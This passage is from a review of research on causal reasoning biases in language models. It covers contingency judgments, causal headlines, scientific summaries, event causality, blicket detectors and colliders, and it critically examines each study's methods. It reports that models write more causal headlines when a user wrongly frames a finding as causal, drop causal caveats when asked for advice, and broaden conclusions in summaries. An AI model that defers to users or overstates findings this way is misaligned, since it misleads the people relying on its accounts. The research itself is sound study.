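Psychologists study this tendency in people with the contingency judgment task. Participants see records of patients, usually one at a time, showing who took a drug and who recovered. They then rate how effective the drug is. In a null-contingency version, the recovery rate is the same with and without the drug, as in this example:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
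|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Did not take it | 15 | 5 | 75% |

The recovery rate is the same with the drug (30/40) as without it (15/20), so ΔP is 0 and the estimated causal strength is also 0. But half of the 60 patients took the drug and recovered, and anyone who remembers mainly those patients will think it works. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes a version in which 80% of patients recover whether or not they take the medication, and the average participant still concludes that it is effective.

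Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave the task to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They generated 1,000 null-contingency lists of 20 to 100 patients, ten for each of 100 pairs of a treatment and an illness. They asked each model to imagine being a doctor or a medical researcher and to rate the treatment, replying only with a number from 0 (not effective) through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 (totally effective).

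| Model | Mean rating | Median rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.2 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 50 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 50 | 28.5% |

In a 2025 follow-up with the same main title, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues ran the task ten times per list and got similar means of 75.7, 40.5 and 33.1. This is not an independent replication, because the models are the same and the follow-up's results for a single run at default settings match the 2024 figures exactly. The follow-up also gives identical means and standard deviations for the ten runs and for a separate run with randomness turned off, so one of those sets was probably copied by mistake.

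In 2024, Carro and colleagues wrote that the ratings resembled those of human participants, but they had not tested any people. In the follow-up, they concluded that the methods differed too much for a fair comparison with published human scores. For example, people usually have to remember the patients, while the models have the whole list in their prompts. Forgetting some patients might lead a person to overrate the drug, but it can't explain the models' ratings.

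### When is a rating above zero a mistake?

Psychologists usually count any rating above zero as a causal illusion, because they take the correct answer to be that there is no connection. *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* uses this definition, as do Carro and colleagues. But equal recovery rates among 60 patients don't prove that a drug does nothing, since chance could easily hide a weak effect.

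A Bayesian learner that uses the noisy-OR formula and starts with a uniform prior over both strengths would, after seeing the table above, have an average estimate of about 0.25 for the drug's strength. This estimate is above zero because the true recovery rates might differ a little in either direction, and the learner assumed from the start that the drug could not do harm. Another learner might begin with even odds that the drug has no effect. The table raises that probability to about 67%, and the learner's average estimate of the strength falls to about 0.08. Ratings of 8 or 25 would therefore be reasonable under some priors, but both are far below GPT-4o mini's average of 75.

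The ratings of the other two models are harder to judge. In the one list the 2025 paper prints in full, 13 of 26 treated patients and 3 of 6 untreated patients recover. The learner with the uniform prior would estimate a strength of about 0.22 from this list, and Gemini's mean of 33 isn't far above that. But the ratings are not estimates of causal strength, since the prompt defines 50 only as "quite effective". A model that reported the recovery rate of treated patients would also answer 50 for this list, the median rating of both Claude and Gemini. The list also begins with 13 treated patients in a row who recovered, and Carro and colleagues did not test whether the order mattered.

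The lists don't show who decided which patients got the drug. If doctors gave it mainly to the sickest, equal recovery rates would suggest that it helped. People don't seem to rely on this reasoning. According to *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients to treated and non-treated*, telling people that patients were assigned at random does not weaken the illusion. The prompts for the language models did not mention random assignment.

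Carro and colleagues included one check on prior knowledge. Some lists concerned real treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and others concerned invented ones, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn". If the models had relied on knowledge of real drugs, they should have rated the invented ones lower, but in the follow-up they rated them slightly higher, if anything. Knowledge of particular drugs is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model could still have a general expectation that treatments work or that effects are positive. The prompt encouraged such an expectation with the statement that the medicine could resolve the patient's crisis immediately.

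The follow-up also used a statistical test to reject the hypothesis that each model's ratings centre on zero. But the scale has no values below zero, so uncertainty or noise can only raise the ratings. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply avoid extreme numbers.

A better test would include drugs that work. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* separates how readily people report a cause from how well they tell real causes from absent ones, which the usual task mixes together. In one experiment it describes, people reported more causal links when the outcome was more frequent, but they were no better or worse at detecting real links. If a model rates useless drugs at 75 and highly effective ones at 98, it can tell them apart and is just using the top of the scale, whereas a rating of 76 for the effective drugs would mean that it can't. Carro and colleagues tested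 only useless drugs and left this comparison to future work. Not every model ignores the counts, since GPT-4 adjusted its estimates to them in Zhu and Griffiths's experiments on its prior for causal strength.

The 2024 paper also tests models on superstitions. In each of 100 prompts, the model read a common belief, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and two testimonies that undermined it. In one, the bad luck came before the supposed cause, and the other offered a more plausible explanation. The model then rated how likely the outcome was, given the cause. The mean rating was 57 for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. However, the models were asked for P(outcome | cause), which can be well above zero even when the cause has no influence, because people who break mirrors sometimes have bad luck for other reasons.

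### Causal headlines from correlational studies

A rating scale can itself create an apparent bias, so it helps to look at what models write. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2024) gave the same three models 100 abstracts about coincidental correlations, including one between UFO sightings in Utah and the number of US patents, and asked for a catchy news headline. The larger paper of December 2024 used 1,000 such abstracts and asked for headlines in two roles, a journalist and a senior researcher writing for a university website. The researchers sorted the headlines by hand and counted one as causal if it stated a causal link outright or with a hedge such as "may".

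| Model | Causal headlines as a journalist | Causal headlines as a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

For comparison, Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study that found causal exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The models' rates are in roughly the same range, although the press releases were about different research.

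Stating in the abstract that correlation does not imply causation did not always reduce causal headlines. GPT-4o mini wrote slightly more of them for abstracts with this warning than for abstracts with causal wording. But Claude, in the role of a journalist, wrote headlines that claimed only a correlation more often for abstracts with the warning (85.7%) than for those with causal wording (71.7%).

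In the smaller study, Carro and colleagues also tried a prompt in which the user wrongly described the finding as causal. All three models wrote causal headlines more often, and GPT-4o mini's rate rose the most, by 17%. These increases may reflect deference to the user more than the models' own causal conclusions.

The headlines are weak evidence of what the models would conclude if asked directly. The prompt asked for something catchy, and many of the abstracts read like jokes. One headline in the causal category, "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", is more a pun than a claim about wind power. Journalists also exaggerate in headlines, so a model that learned the style from news text would produce the same pattern.

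### Summaries that claim more than their sources

Summaries of scientific papers are a more serious test because the user wants an accurate account of a real study. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals. The originals were 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full medical articles.

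They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It can drop a limit on who the finding applies to, so a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general. It can change the past tense, which describes what happened in one study, to the present tense, which suggests a general truth. Or it can turn a finding into a recommendation.

When simply asked for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B added at least one such broadening in 71% of its summaries of medical abstracts, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 22%. The paper's most widely quoted range, 26–73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, is instead the share of summaries with a broad conclusion minus the share of original abstracts with one, over several prompts. For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's plain summaries of them had a broad conclusion, which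 gives 45%.

To compare the models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used the 100 full articles, all of which medical experts had already summarised for other doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in 600 summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe the models' summaries as nearly five times more likely to contain one, but 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for instance, the models' figure would be about 76%, less than twice the human rate.

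Peters and Chin-Yee measured the breadth of claims in general, not only causal ones. In one medical abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes, but ChatGPT-4o turned this correlation into a cause by writing that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". In another case, DeepSeek changed "was associated" to "is associated", which broadens the claim without making it causal. Peters and Chin-Yee list both as broader claims, so we can't tell from their totals how often the models invented a causal link.

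A prompt that told models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request. Most models showed this increase, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. Summaries from all three Claude models did not differ significantly in breadth from the originals. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Such a large effect from a sampling setting would be surprising if the tendency came entirely from a fixed assumption about how far findings generalise.

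Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations for why models overgeneralise. Models could have learned to do so from their training text, since scientists often overgeneralise in their own papers. Reinforcement learning could also have rewarded confident, widely applicable answers. They suspect this may explain why most of the newer models in their sample did worse than the older ones. Their data can't separate the two explanations because they tested only finished models.

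### Unrelated events in a text

In event causality identification, a model reads a passage and decides whether one event in it caused another. Gao and colleagues found that GPT models answer yes too often. Zhao and Yan later measured this problem in several models in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026), using EventStoryLine, a collection of texts with labelled pairs of events. In one sentence, a lawyer argued that an actress should stay at a treatment centre until a judge approved her placement. The pair "argued" and "approves" is labelled as not causal, but Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, answered that the first event caused the second.

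Zhao and Yan define a causal hallucination rate:

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs

A model that always answers yes scores 100, and a model that is equally accurate on both kinds of pair scores 0. A model that guesses at random also scores about 0, so they report the average of the two accuracies as well. From these two numbers, one can work out how often each model answered yes:

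| Model | Yes to causal pairs | Yes to non-causal pairs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94.7% | 88.8% | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.8% | 82.6% | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.3% | 71.3% | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.9% | 71.4% | 17.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.1% | 64.4% | 14.7 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after fine-tuning | 69.1% | 37.1% | 32.0 |

This test includes real causal pairs, which the contingency studies lacked. It shows that the models strongly tended to answer yes and were also poor at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones. GPT-4 answered yes to non-causal pairs almost as often as to causal ones.

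The last row shows how Qwen2.5-1.5B changed after Zhao and Yan fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning about such pairs. Its false positives fell by more than half, and also fell on two other datasets. The fine-tuned model distinguished the two kinds of pair much better, although it missed about 31% of the real causal links, compared with 5% before. Training on only yes or no labels helped far less and left the false positive rate at about 77%. The training on reasoning was at most one pass over roughly 7,000 examples. If so little training can change the tendency to report unsupported causes this much, that tendency in a finished model may depend a good deal on its most recent training.

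A yes can also reflect a general tendency to answer yes more than a judgement about the events. Zhao and colleagues report that small models may mainly have learned superficial answer templates for this task. That could help explain why this small Qwen model answered yes so often, even though Qwen models inferred causes too rarely in other tests.

But a tendency to answer yes can't explain all the errors. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one variable directly causes another. If rain causes accidents only by making roads wet, for example, it causes them indirectly. Models wrongly reported a direct link for 40.0% of such indirect pairs and 36.0% of pairs in which the second variable directly causes the first, but for only 28.2% of other pairs without a direct link. A model that just answered yes too often would make this mistake at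 about the same rate in every group. When models stated their confidence in a false positive, they gave it a score of 80 or more out of 100 at least 78% of the time for each kind of pair.

Similar wording may cause some of these errors. In *CLEAR-3K* (2025), models judged whether one statement explained another, and they were more likely to answer yes when the two shared vocabulary or concepts. Larger models recognised more valid explanations, but this overlap also misled them more easily.

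A model that gives a wrong answer may still have worked out the right one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared models' yes or no answers with answers read out from their internal activations. When the evidence in the prompt went against common sense, the readout still matched the answer that the evidence supported, while the model's own answer was often weak or misleading. However, the model may not have been using that information, since the direction in the activations that carried it could not be used to switch the final answer.

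### Newer models and requests for advice

The contingency and headline studies used models from 2024. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four newer models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). It used six business scenarios in which a correlation did not justify a causal conclusion. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings.

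Each model received every scenario with two different requests, one for an academic examination of the data from the perspective of causal relationships and one for management advice. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, compared with 7% to 18% of the advisory answers.

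Almost all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted a recommendation or help presenting one, and only 1 of 200 answers was cautious. Okumura then asked the models to reconsider their advice from the perspective of causal relationships, without naming a problem. After that, 73% of Gemini's answers were cautious, as were at least 93% of the answers from each of the other models.

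These models could evidently identify weak causal evidence, but they rarely mentioned the weakness when the user wanted a recommendation. A fixed prior about how often correlations are causal would not explain this difference, because it would not change when the user was preparing for a management meeting. Okumura suspects that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution, but did not test any base models.

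The study's design accounts for part of the gap. The academic prompt asked for the same kind of analysis that the scoring rewarded. Most answers were also limited to about 1,000 tokens, which could have cut off caveats near the end of long advice. An answer can also leave out a caveat without claiming a cause. Claude Opus 4.7 scored all the answers, including its own, though Okumura separately scored 50 of them and agreed with it on 90%.

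Okumura's experiment does not show how these newer models would rate a useless drug. Carro and colleagues asked their models for only a number, without an explanation, so the models could not count the patients in writing or reconsider. A model that could do either might well give a different rating.

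## How do models assume that several causes combine?

The tests with useless drugs and unrelated events involved one possible cause at a time. Many effects have several causes, so a learner also needs an assumption about how causes combine. Under a disjunctive (OR) rule, any one cause is enough, as when either of two buttons can ring a bell. Under a conjunctive (AND) rule, the effect occurs only when all the causes are present, as when a vault opens only with two keys.

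When language models have to infer from evidence how causes combine, many favour OR rules, where either cause is enough, and miss AND rules, where both are needed, even when the evidence supports AND. Human adults often do the same. But when the prompt states that two causes each produce an effect, most models reason about them more strictly than people do. Nearly all of these models had already been post-trained, so we can't tell how much of this behaviour comes from pretraining.

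### The blicket detector

The standard test of AND and OR rules is the blicket detector, which the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. This toy machine lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Blickets look no different from other objects, so the player has to find them by trying combinations. The player also has to find out whether one blicket is enough (OR) or the machine needs all of them (AND). With N objects there are 2^N possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 2^(N+1) hypotheses, or 32 for four objects and 512 for eight.

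Psychologists test which rule people expect by showing them evidence that fits more than one rule. People first see how a machine responds to one set of objects, and then how it responds to three new ones, A, B and C. The machine stays dark with A alone and with B alone, but lights up with A and C together. Nobody tries C alone. If one blicket is enough to light the machine, C must be the only blicket, but if the machine needs two, both A and C are blickets. Asking people whether A is a blicket therefore shows which rule they assume.

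In the first phase, the experimenter can provide evidence for AND by showing two objects that light up the machine together but not separately. Four-year-olds who see this tend to conclude that A is a blicket, while adults often stay with OR and say that it isn't. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the adults' "conjunctive handicap" and notes that psychologists have found it in several cultures. Staying with OR is a mistake, because no OR rule could have produced the first-phase evidence unless the machine sometimes fails. Children do not seem to have the same difficulty. According to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), they infer both kinds of rule equally well given enough evidence.

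### How language models do on the test

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, were the first to give this problem to language models. They described two machines to GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, with three examples of each machine. In half of the conditions, the examples showed that one machine followed OR and the other AND. The prompt then described a third machine in enough detail to identify its blickets, so the models did not have to choose tests.

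GPT-3 found every blicket but also named between one and seven wrong objects each time. When the prompt closely followed the script for children, PaLM identified the blickets correctly for both AND machines and for neither OR machine. If anything, this suggests a preference for AND, but the evidence is very weak because only one answer is reported per condition. The result is still relevant to pretraining because PaLM behaved like a base model and went on writing indefinitely after its answer.

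A year later, *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found that LaMDA, another Google model, did worse on causal reasoning than in any other domain. It scored between 0.44 and 1.12 on the AND and OR tasks, compared with 3.42 on a simple problem about gears. The paper suggested that models might not be able to learn this kind of reasoning from language alone. Newer language models have solved many blicket problems, but their success depends on the rule.

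*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found the disjunctive preference in a much larger set of experiments. The experiments used a text-game version of the blicket detector with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. At each step, the model could put one object on the machine or take one off. After at most 32 steps, it had to classify each object as a blicket or not. The models tested included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Gemma 3.

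The models were generally less accurate when the machine followed the AND rule, and they were least accurate when there were also eight objects. This gap persisted across three descriptions of the game, one of which defined a blicket mathematically, and across several ways of asking the model to reason before acting. A simple program that always chose the most informative test found all the blickets under both rules.

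GX-Chen and colleagues also gave eight models the test with objects A, B and C. Even after seeing clear evidence for AND, most tended to say that A was not a blicket, so their answers resembled adults' answers more than four-year-olds'.

Samiei and colleagues later gave a similar game to six models and to adults who chose their own tests. Two of the four objects were blickets, and an answer counted as correct only if it named the right blickets and the right rule.

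| Player | Correct with AND | Correct with OR |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

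Every player did better with OR, but the gap varied widely. DeepSeek's reasoning model solved every OR machine and only a third of the AND machines, while GPT-5 was nearly perfect on both. The 24 games per rule were six arrangements of blickets, each played four times with randomness turned off, so they provide less evidence than 24 different arrangements would, though the largest gaps are still too large to dismiss as noise.

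### A biased prior or a poor choice of tests

A player can miss an AND rule because it considers the rule unlikely, or because it never runs the tests that would reveal it. To separate these explanations, GX-Chen and colleagues gave four models records of games already played by either GPT-4o or the program that chose the most informative tests. All four models identified blickets under AND more accurately from the program's records than from GPT-4o's, so poor testing explains part of their difficulty.

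Even with the program's records, only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score on AND machines, and GPT-4o still did worse with AND than with OR. An ordinary prior in favour of OR can't explain these remaining errors. The program's tests eliminate every hypothesis but one, so a Bayesian learner that gave AND any probability would end up certain of the right answer. GPT-4o gave AND some probability, since better records improved its answers. More likely, it did not work through all the evidence and defaulted to OR where its reasoning was incomplete.

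The choice of tests can favour OR. Samiei and colleagues argue that an AND rule takes more tests to identify, because a success with two objects doesn't show whether both were necessary. This is true for a player who starts with single objects, as the average adult in their study did, but the two rules are mirror images. The machine stays dark under AND if at least one blicket is missing, just as it lights up under OR if at least one blicket is on it.

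Suppose A and B are the blickets among four objects, A to D, and the player tests each object alone. Under OR, A and B light up the machine while C and D don't, which leaves one hypothesis. Under AND, the machine stays dark all four times, and any of the 11 sets of two or more objects could still be the blickets. Now suppose the player instead tests all the objects but one, leaving out a different object each time. Under AND, the machine stays dark when A or B is missing and lights up when C or D is missing, which again leaves one hypothesis. Under OR, the machine lights up all four times, which leaves 11 hypotheses.

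An AND rule is no harder to find than an OR rule for a player who considers both and chooses tests well. In the experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues, the program needed about as many actions for one as for the other. The habit of testing single objects first suits OR rules but would make AND rules harder to find, even for a player with no prior preference between them.

#### What people gain from choosing their own tests

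The adult data from Samiei and colleagues also show that people can differ in how much they learn from the same evidence. One group of 102 adults chose their own tests, and another 102 adults each watched a record of one of those players' tests and results. With AND machines, 69% of the active players identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. More of the active players also identified the rule (82%, compared with 69% of the observers), but with 51 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

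A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another player's tests. Only 12% identified the right objects on AND machines. Planning tests was evidently not enough to find the objects, and seeing results that didn't match the tests they had planned may have confused people.

Some active players may have stopped testing too soon. Adults ran an average of 9.6 tests on AND machines, but those who gave a fully correct answer averaged 11.2. The 17 who failed must therefore have averaged about 6.3, close to the 6.4 that adults averaged on OR machines.

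#### Prompts that improve the tests

GX-Chen and colleagues treated the preference for OR as a skewed prior and tried to flatten it without retraining the model. The model proposes hypotheses about the machine, and a program discards duplicates and gives the rest equal weight. The model then chooses tests that should eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and the list shrinks as results come in. Models that started with more distinct hypotheses ran better tests and gave better answers. With enough hypotheses, the gap between AND and OR disappeared.

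This is a practical remedy, but it doesn't prove that the prior was at fault. A longer list is more likely to contain the correct hypothesis, and a written list helps a model track what the evidence has excluded.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models try to disprove their own guesses. Its blicket games had four or eight objects, two or three blickets, and an AND, OR or exclusive-or rule. In each of 192 games, the model alternated between stating a guess and running a test, for up to 45 rounds. With a plain prompt, success rates ranged from 11% for the small Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off to 80% for QwQ-32B. Models solved more games if they more often tested combinations that should not light the machine if their guess was right.

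The researchers then told the models to take one property of their previous test and try its opposite. This instruction raised the success rate of Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode from 57% to 86%. The other reasoning models gained between 2 and 11 percentage points, while Qwen3-32B without reasoning mode fell from 64% to 56%. The researchers also fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on their own answers to this kind of instruction in a number puzzle. Both models then did better on the blicket games, although not as well as with the instruction in the prompt.

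The main results combine the three rules, so they do not show whether poor testing hurts more with AND than with OR. The measure of disproof also has a weakness. Suppose A and C together light up the machine, and the model guesses that C is the only blicket. The best way to expose an AND rule is to try C alone. If the guess were right, C alone would light up the machine, so this test counts as confirming, even though it could prove the guess wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, which psychologists had already raised about the original number puzzle.

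### Two causes with one effect

The other main line of research tells the model what the causes are and asks how likely each one is. It uses a causal structure called a collider, in which two separate causes share one effect:

C1 → E ← C2

Suppose that each cause is present with probability 0.5, independently of the other, and has a causal strength of 0.8. Nothing else can produce the effect. By the noisy-OR formula, the effect then has a probability of 0.8 if one cause is present and 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.96 if both are. Each of the four combinations of present and absent causes has a probability of 0.25, so the overall probability of the effect is:

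P(E) = 0.25 × (0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.96) = 0.64

Seeing the effect makes each cause more likely. The probability that C1 is present rises from 0.5 to:

P(C1 | E) = 0.25 × (0.8 + 0.96) / 0.64 ≈ 0.69

If we then learn that C2 was present, we have less need of C1 to account for the effect, and its probability falls again:

P(C1 | E, C2) = 0.96 / (0.96 + 0.8) ≈ 0.55

This fall is called explaining away. If C2 is absent instead, C1 must be present, because nothing else could have produced the effect. Researchers often measure explaining away as the probability of C1 when C2 is absent minus its probability when C2 is present, which here is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

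C1 and C2 are independent causes, so until we know whether the effect occurred, the presence of C2 doesn't change the probability of C1. A person or model that rates C1 as more likely because C2 is present commits a Markov violation. Psychologists have found both weak explaining away and Markov violations in many experiments with people.

#### The first comparison with people

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), Dettki, Lake and colleagues gave four chat models questions about colliders, in which two causes share an effect. Forty-eight undergraduates had answered the same questions in a 2017 experiment. The questions came with short cover stories about weather, economics or sociology. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The models and the students were told which variables were present or absent and rated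 the likelihood of another from 0 to 100.

GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, and they also showed larger Markov violations than the students. Claude came closest to treating the causes as independent, while GPT-4o wrongly treated one cause as making the other slightly less likely.

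The human ratings covered a narrower range than the models', perhaps because the students answered with a slider that started at 50, whereas the models typed a number. If the students tended to leave the slider near the middle, every difference between their ratings would shrink, including the one that measures explaining away.

#### More models and harder prompts

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, using the same human data. Most models scored well above the students' explaining-away score of about 0.1. Most also had Markov violations close to zero, although a minority linked the causes as people do.

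The researchers then made the prompts harder. They replaced meaningful names such as "urbanisation" with random strings, so that the models could rely less on world knowledge, and inserted irrelevant sentences, some of them from the other cover stories. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made Markov violations more common, though still less common than in people. Asking the models to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar answers under all eight combinations of prompts, while the answers of smaller and older models changed much more.

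Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models still reasoned strictly when the names were random, so they were evidently using the structure in the prompt rather than relying on knowing more about weather or economics than students do. There were no human data for the harder prompts, so we can't tell whether people would have been as distracted.

#### Is weak explaining away an error?

The prompts did not state how strong the causes were or how often the effect occurred without them. Dettki and colleagues estimated the assumed values by fitting a noisy-OR model to each set of answers in the larger study. Most language models answered as if the stated causes were strong and almost nothing else could produce the effect. People gave more weight to causes that the story did not mention.

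This difference could account for much of the gap in explaining away. If each cause has a strength of 0.5 and background causes produce the effect 30% of the time, the ideal score falls from 0.45 to about 0.12, which is close to the students' score. A low score alone therefore doesn't prove an error, because people may have been sensibly allowing for causes that the problem didn't mention. Other analyses do find that people explain away less than they should.

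Markov violations are harder to excuse, because people in the experiment were told that the causes were independent. Most of the models in the larger study did better than people on this measure. But the models' strictness could be a weakness outside the laboratory. For example, a doctor who assumes that the two listed causes of a symptom are the only possible ones will become too confident in one when a test rules out the other.

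### Why models resemble people in only one of the tasks

Models share the adult preference for OR in the blicket game but mostly do not share people's errors with colliders. Differences between generations of models are not enough to explain this contrast, because GPT-4o showed both patterns. It favoured OR in the blicket experiments by GX-Chen and colleagues, and it explained away more strongly than people in the first collider study.

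Newer models seem to do better at both tasks. GPT-3.5 failed to explain away, unlike most of the models in the 2026 study. GPT-5 nearly closed the gap between AND and OR, but GPT-5 mini, also a newer model, still had a gap of 33 percentage points.

Task format does not fully explain the results either. The blicket game usually requires a long series of actions, while a collider question needs only one answer. But in the test with objects A, B and C, the model also answers only one question, after reading a finished record, and most models still favoured OR.

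The amount of information in the prompt probably matters more. A collider prompt supplies the causal graph, and the 2026 version also states that each cause can bring about the effect independently, so the model only has to apply that structure. A model playing the blicket game has to infer the structure, and the prompts from GX-Chen and colleagues mentioned only "some hidden rule".

An experiment in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) fits this explanation. The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the rule was either AND or OR and described both. The model then identified the blickets and the rule correctly in every game, under both rules. Similarly, in 2022, PaLM was given two worked examples and solved both the AND and OR machines when the prompt also included definitions of the two rules, but solved neither machine without those definitions.

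Neither result is conclusive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was newer than most of the models that had shown a preference for OR, and Alderete and colleagues did not test it without the description of the rules. A direct test would be to run one model on the same game with and without that description.

The model did not score perfectly in some of the other conditions. In some games, the rule changed without warning after the model had found it. When the model continued testing after the change, it gave the right answer in 79 of 81 games (98%) if the new rule needed only one object, and in 80% of games if it needed three objects together. In games where the right pair of objects lit up the machine only 70% of the time, accuracy was about three quarters. The model may have struggled to consider that a cause could be unreliable, much as the models in the collider studies treated stated causes as nearly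 certain to work.

The two sets of results are also less contradictory than they first appear, because explaining away is correct only if the causes combine by something like OR. If C1 and C2 instead work only together, with a joint strength of 0.8, and background causes produce the effect 10% of the time, seeing the effect raises the probability of C1 from 0.5 to 0.82. Learning that C2 was present raises it further, to 0.89.

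A model that always assumed OR would therefore do well on the collider questions and badly on AND machines, as GPT-4o did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro raised their estimate of one cause when the other was present, as someone who assumed AND would. But they also linked the causes without information about the effect, which an AND rule would not justify, so they were probably just associating the two causes.

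Researchers could test this by telling models that both causes are necessary and checking whether explaining away reverses. In 2025, Dettki and colleagues listed conjunctive causes as a topic for future work, but their larger study again used only independent causes.

GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that models learned the preference for OR from text written by adults. The collider results complicate this idea, because models could also have learned weak explaining away and Markov violations from adults' writing. Either those habits appear less often in writing, or later training removed them from most models. Apart from the few answers from PaLM, these studies contain no evidence from base models that could decide between these explanations.

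## Which explanations do models prefer?

People prefer explanations with fewer causes, tend to blame whoever broke a rule, and tend to accept that things happen for a purpose. The verb used to describe an event can also affect which of two people they hold responsible for it. Researchers have tested only this verb effect at length on base models. Some base models show it, but more weakly than people do, and it can disappear when the language or even the characters' names change. Evidence on the other preferences comes mostly from chat models, which often miss the simplest explanation and agree only loosely with people about who caused an accident.

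Philosophers use the term "inference to the best explanation" for choosing the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the choice depends on their prior probabilities.

### One cause or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, while two other diseases caused one each. When the students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. This was a sensible guess, because if each disease affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, having the single disease is 15 times as likely as having both of the others.

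Another 144 students learned how common each disease was. In one version, 50 of 750 aliens had the disease that caused both symptoms, 268 had one of the other two diseases, and 280 had the other. The probability of the single disease was 50/750 ≈ 0.067, and the probability of the pair was twice as high, at (268/750) × (280/750) ≈ 0.133. The pair was more likely in six of the eight versions, but 71% of all the students chose the single disease. Even when the pair was ten times as likely, more than a third chose the single disease. As a group, the students chose like a Bayesian who weighed the numbers correctly but started with a prior of roughly 79% in favour of the simpler explanation.

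That extra factor of four is hard to defend, because the disease rates already supply the prior. Some students may not have multiplied the rates, though 69% solved a similar problem on the next page. The question also asked for the most "satisfying" explanation rather than the most likely one, but about half of the students justified their choice by its probability. In a later experiment, the preference no longer held when the evidence clearly favoured two causes.

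#### Do models find the simplest explanation?

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models produce simple explanations of their own. Their benchmark, INABHYD, builds each problem in four steps:

1. A program creates a family tree of invented categories, with rules such as "each gergit is a dalpist", and gives the categories members and properties.
2. It hides some of these facts. The hidden facts are the correct answer.
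3. It generates observations that the hidden facts would explain.
4. It turns the remaining facts and the observations into ordinary sentences.

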